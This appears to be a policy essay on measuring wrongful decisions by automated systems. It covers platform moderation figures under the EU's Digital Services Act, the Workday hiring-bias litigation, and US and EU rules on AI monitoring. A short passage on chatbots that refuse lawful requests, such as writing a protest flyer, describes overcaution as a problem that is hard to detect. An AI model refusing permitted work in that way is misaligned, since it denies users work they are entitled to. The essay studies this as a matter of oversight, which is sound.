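Facebook restored the same share of the posts it removed for cybersecurity and for hate speech, but users complained about under 3% of the cybersecurity removals and 21% of the hate-speech removals. Restorations were therefore much higher relative to the number of complaints for cybersecurity, which makes those removals look very inaccurate and the hate-speech removals look fairly accurate.

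The last column also differs from the error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed and those that Facebook failed to correct on appeal. Some restored posts may also have broken the rules, and some complaints concern removals from an earlier period. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for challenging decisions do not comply with the DSA. If the procedures discourage people from appealing, more mistakes will go uncorrected.

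Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' official figures for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed 39% of 45.3 million decisions overall, but TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube under 10%. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users for filing unfounded complaints. Its low reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, receives more unfounded complaints or rejects more valid ones.

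### Checking a random sample of removals

A platform can estimate its error rate much better by checking a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such a test. Reviewers recheck a sample of posts that Meta has acted against to decide whether each one broke the rules. Sometimes two people review the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

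Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct decisions at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 9% and 8% were wrong. If 9% of Facebook's removals in the EU a year earlier were also wrong, that would be about 2.1 million posts, nearly three times as many as Facebook restored after complaints. The comparison is rough because the 91% is a worldwide average from a later period.

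Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also reports that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 posts, a more flattering figure. Most posts are harmless and never at risk of removal, so this rate would be low even if a large share of removals were mistakes. With hundreds of billions of posts each quarter, even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean tens of millions of wrong removals.

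Averages can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed in March 2026 that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Meta did not say how many posts the bug affected or whose they were.

The random samples would be most useful for this purpose if Meta reported the results by subgroup. The closest public figures are for language. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 4.1% of all automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate was 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. (The overall rate is lower than any of these, apparently because it covers other kinds of decision as well.)

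These gaps are large enough to investigate, but they do not prove that the filters work worst in Maltese. Maltese speakers may appeal more often, or reviewers may be quicker to accept their appeals. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Checking an equal-sized random sample of removals in each language would settle the question.

TikTok's published figures are hard to reconcile. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and confirmed 97.6% of the automatic decisions as accurate. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automatic removals, but by Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints. The complaints may also cover other matters, such as suspended accounts, or TikTok may use a different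 standard when it measures accuracy.

Changes in what platforms count also make trends unreliable. TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million removals for the first half of the year, but the later total was the first to include comments. The European Commission has since standardised these reports, and platforms published the first ones in the new format in February 2026.

### A public record of billions of decisions

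The EU also keeps a database to which platforms must send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from eight platforms, covering eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They found no significant change in reported moderation around the vote. They could not tell whether moderation had stayed the same or the structure of the database had hidden a change.

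Companies' entries in the database sometimes contradict what they publish elsewhere. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. Using the database to compare automated and human mistakes would therefore have produced badly misleading results.

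Each entry in the database has 35 fields, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites research showing that most platforms give little more than a generic reference to a breach of their terms. The database must also exclude personal data (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Researchers can use it to count decisions and compare the reasons platforms give. But without the post or any information about its author, they cannot judge whether a removal was right or whether one group lost more lawful posts than another.

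### When an outside body reviews the decision

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. In December 2025, a Czech photographer asked one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The picture complied with Meta's rules because the nipples were blurred. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

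The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and issued 10,285 decisions. In 72% of these, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

| What the platform had done | Cases in which the Centre examined the content | Share in which it disagreed with the platform |
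|---|---|---|
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left up a post that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Counting default decisions as proof of error would raise the overall figure from 59% to 88%. In Maynard's compilation, platforms lost 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025, and default rulings probably account for much of that. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a German body where two of them work, found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified overall, but 72.1% when it could review the substance.

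These rulings are good evidence about individual posts, because someone outside the company has looked at the content, but poor evidence about how often platforms make mistakes. By Maynard's count, users filed only about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. People who go that far have probably lost something important to them or have a strong case.

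The Centre disagreed with 45% of the hate-speech removals it examined and with 70% of the decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech. These results show that a platform can wrongly remove some posts and wrongly leave up others under the same policy, so removing more or fewer posts overall would not fix both problems.

### Restrictions with nothing to appeal

Platforms can also demote a post, showing it to fewer people without removing it. Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 list about 10 million demotions, most of them for misinformation identified by fact-checkers. Users complained about 17% of the demotions for nudity, and Facebook lifted 56% of the ones they complained about. People evidently challenge demotions when they know about them.

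A user who isn't told that a post was demoted sees only that fewer people respond, which could also mean that the post was dull. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside review body, began accepting disputes about demotions only in March 2026. Meta says that a demoted post has not necessarily broken its rules, so it is not always clear what would count as a mistaken demotion.

Chatbot users have even less to challenge, because when a chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer, for example, there is no post to restore. The user can reword the request, try another chatbot or give up, and none of these produces a complaint that outsiders could count. Companies could add a button for reporting unjustified refusals and have people check a random sample of all refusals, as Meta does with removals.

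Few users would notice soft censorship and press the button, so reviewers would have to sample ordinary answers as well.

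## Laws that require monitoring, and lawsuits that force disclosure

A company can check a random sample of its own decisions at any time, but outsiders usually need a law or a court order to see its records. In the United States, people who suspect a hiring tool of discrimination have mostly had to sue. The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does.

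### A hundred rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that another was for a job whose requirements mirrored the work he was already doing on contract for Hewlett Packard.

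The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If every application had that chance of success, fewer than one person in 2,000 would get no offer from 100 applications in a row. But chances differ, and people with good prospects soon take a job and stop applying. Long runs of rejections therefore happen mostly to people whose chances are low, for fair or unfair reasons. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but it could come from an employer's own simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, rather than from an AI tool.

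Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. This is a better defense against a claim of disparate treatment than one of disparate impact, because a model can disadvantage a group through proxies. For example, Mobley's résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, which is a strong clue to his age, race and sex.

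### Why a software company can be an employer's agent

US job-discrimination statutes bind employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. She let the case proceed on the theory that Workday is an agent, since employers had allegedly delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview.

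Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, as Workday's allegedly does. She saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a human recruiter who does the same work.

Her best argument was a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

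The argument is weaker for disparate impact, where an employer can be liable without knowing what its tool does. But an applicant who had to sue each employer separately might find too few older applicants at any one employer to show a gap. Only a claim against the vendor could combine applicants across employers. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that the court has rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate, and the case now rests on disparate impact.

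### The age collective

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020, so that they could join his age claim. The order describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

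To make a disparate-impact claim, the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Workday objected that applicants have different qualifications and that employers use its features differently. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, would have the same answer for everyone.

She was applying a lenient standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and the only immediate effect was that applicants could receive a notice. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective. Workday says in its filings that the three challenged features came from two companies, were trained by their developers on different data, and are switched on and configured by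 each customer. If so, one feature could disadvantage older applicants while another did not, and a single answer for the whole collective would be harder to defend.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that the company relied on Congress's failed attempts to extend the law to applicants, and that Judge Lin rejected the argument. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The issue could still decide the case on a later appeal, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that the law does not allow such claims by applicants.

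Lin had also dismissed some claims under California law in March, but she allowed a corrected version on June 22. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, which was enough to apply California law even to applicants who live in other states. Lin also held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

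The judge struck out the plaintiffs' new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. She ruled on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs had added the theory without permission.

### What the plaintiffs have been able to obtain

Before trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a process called discovery. The table shows the results so far of the main requests for data.

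| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| List of Workday's customers | Plaintiffs received it in October 2025 |
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | Court refused |
| Workday's customers' records of applicants | Court refused to order Workday to produce them |
| Workday's federal reports on its own workforce | Court ordered Workday to produce them |

The most consequential ruling, on May 29, 2026, concerned the bias tests. Workday argued that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered the tests because its lawyers had selected the test data, the purpose was legal advice, and it had never given the data to a regulator. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler agreed, even though a public "AI Fact Sheet" said Workday tests for bias. Lin let the decision stand.

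Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for lawyers who defend employers, treats the ruling as a model. It advises companies to have lawyers design any test they want to keep private, to keep that test separate from tests for regulators, and to cite good results in court only if they are ready to release the data. A company that follows this advice can tell the public that it tests for bias without revealing what it found. The best defence of the rule is that companies would test less if opponents could always obtain the results, but the rule gives the most protection to the tests that outsiders can learn least from.

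The applicants' records remain the best source of evidence, but Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Some employers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted in January that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not subpoenaed any outside party since receiving the customer list three months earlier.

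The workforce reports are a poor substitute. The standard federal form counts a company's employees by sex, race and type of job, but it does not cover applicants or age, so nobody can calculate selection rates for older applicants from it.

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

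That last comparison reveals little, because almost everyone who applies for many jobs gets rejections from some employers and no reply from others. A better test would compare the interview rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. Graduation dates could give approximate ages. The plaintiffs would need the employers' records, including the dates when each feature was active. On March 9, 2027, Lin is due to hear Workday's request to break up the collective and the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class action.

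### New York City's published audits

New York City requires employers to publish some figures, to reduce the need for lawsuits. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The employer's real cut-off may be far from the median. For example, a recruiter may read only the top tenth of applicants, and a tool that passes nearly equal shares of two groups at the median could pass very unequal shares at the top tenth.

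The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require figures for age or disability, so even a perfect audit would not detect the disparity that the Workday collective alleges or the rule that iTutorGroup allegedly used. An auditor may also omit impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

Compliance looks poor. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no report broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

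Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but some may go undetected. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Few applicants complain, probably because many do not know that software assessed them.

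### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

New York's law relies on a yearly audit, while the EU's AI Act requires continuing supervision of systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some police work. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names, must collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Employers and agencies that use the systems must also monitor them, keep their automatic logs for at least six months and alert the provider to problems.

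Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected older women could therefore trigger a report. However, a provider would usually have to compare results across groups to notice the discrimination, and a company that never does so will have nothing to report.

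Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documentation the Act requires. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether a breach occurred, they can ask the market regulator to organise a test of the system. This route is more direct than Mobley's, but only public bodies can use it, so an applicant would have to persuade one to act.

Comparing groups can require sensitive data, such as data on race or health, and EU privacy law tightly restricts its use. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex are not among the specially restricted types of data, so companies can analyse them under ordinary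 privacy rules. The original permission covers providers but not employers, who usually hold the applicants' records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to employers.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, a company that sells hiring software in Europe does not yet have to monitor it under the Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. A chatbot's refusal to write a lawful leaflet will seldom count as a serious incident, because few EU laws require a private company to write one.

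### Risks to free expression under the Digital Services Act

The EU's main monitoring duty for speech is in the Digital Services Act, which already applies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider harm to freedom of expression and the right to non-discrimination, including from their own moderation systems. They must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on both.

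The duty requires a platform to consider both the lawful posts that its filter removes and the abuse that the filter misses. But the Act does not specify how to measure wrongful removal, so a platform can describe the risk in general terms without estimating how many lawful posts it removed in Maltese or in one dialect. The Act covers chatbots only if they count as a platform or search engine, or are part of one.

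Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks. Such requests could fill the main gap in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which omits the posts themselves. A team could request random samples of removed posts in several languages. The platform can object that disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security, and the regulator then decides.

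### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have brought part of the European approach to the United States. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department sought to join the case with an equal-protection argument, according to Alston & Bird. The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement.

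DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's AI Act, on May 14, 2026. Most of the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools used in important decisions about people. Companies will have to tell people about these tools, explain decisions and keep records, but the law drops the earlier act's duty to prevent discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

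EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new version removes important safety and testing requirements. The objection is sound about monitoring, because an explanation may help one applicant correct an error but cannot reveal a gap between groups. The records may be more useful, because the attorney general could examine them.

Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and users of AI systems cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Connecticut has gone further. According to Mills, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against such claims since October 1, 2026.

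### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement changed the government's position on cases like Mobley's. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. The agency cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms, and later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. In December 2025, six months before its legal opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

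Supporters of these moves share the department's worry that liability for gaps pushes employers into racial discrimination. This is a real risk with software because a developer can quietly adjust one group's scores. Proving that the job justifies a gap is expensive, so an employer may prefer to eliminate a gap it could have defended.

Civil-rights groups argue that intent is the wrong test for AI systems because they have no intent. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed while his disparate-impact claims survived, which supports their argument. AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed the disparate-impact theory in the case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

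Trump's order does not stop private lawsuits. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted more of them and more claims from state agencies. The order still matters for disclosure, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, whereas a private plaintiff first needs a judge to let the complaint proceed.

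### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The administration's own concern about bias is that developers build political views into their models. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the truthfulness and neutrality principles into contracts, obtain documentation from vendors and give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

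Supporters can fairly say that a government may choose what it buys, and that officials should not rely on a chatbot with a hidden slant. Free-speech critics worry that companies will change the model they sell to everyone to keep one large customer. Civil-rights critics say that an order that singles out one side's ideas as dogma is not neutral, and that a developer might drop legitimate tests for racial bias to avoid looking partisan.

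Compliance will also be difficult to measure. GPT-5.5 did well on a test of even-handedness and badly on a test of equal sentiment, so it could pass or fail depending on which test an agency chose. The documentation may be more useful than any score, but vendors give it to the agency and the public may never see it.

### When correcting a model counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has extended the argument beyond government contracts. In December 2025, the president ordered it to explain when state laws that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI conflict with federal law. On July 1, 2026, it published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which says that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so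 to obey a state law such as Colorado's. A company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by being honest about the aims of its model.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal extends deception from what companies say about their products to how they design them. According to Spencer Fane, ordinary mistakes and blocking illegal content would not in themselves be violations. The statement would be guidance, not a binding rule, so a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides a state's.

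Colorado is a weak example for the FTC to use, because by July the state had repealed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The broader argument is also weak when a tool makes more mistakes about one group because it had too little data, since correcting the tool improves accuracy and deceives nobody. The same is true of changing what the US hospital score predicts. The argument is stronger when qualifications differ between groups and a developer secretly changes scores to equalise selection rates, because an employer that buys those scores as estimates of ability would have reason to feel misled.

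In a joint comment, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the agency decide which outputs are accurate enough, and that the offer to accept disclaimers makes this worse. It also argues that the FTC lacks the authority to override state AI laws, and that the proposal's vague standards would let officials informally pressure developers.

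The objection is strongest for chatbots. The FTC's theory would let officials penalise an answer about a disputed election because they considered it inaccurate. In principle, it could also be used against a company that secretly instructed its chatbot to play down a massacre, and many free-speech advocates would welcome that use. The danger would be smaller if the agency only checked whether companies had described their instructions honestly, since investigators can compare a public statement with an internal document without ruling on history or politics.
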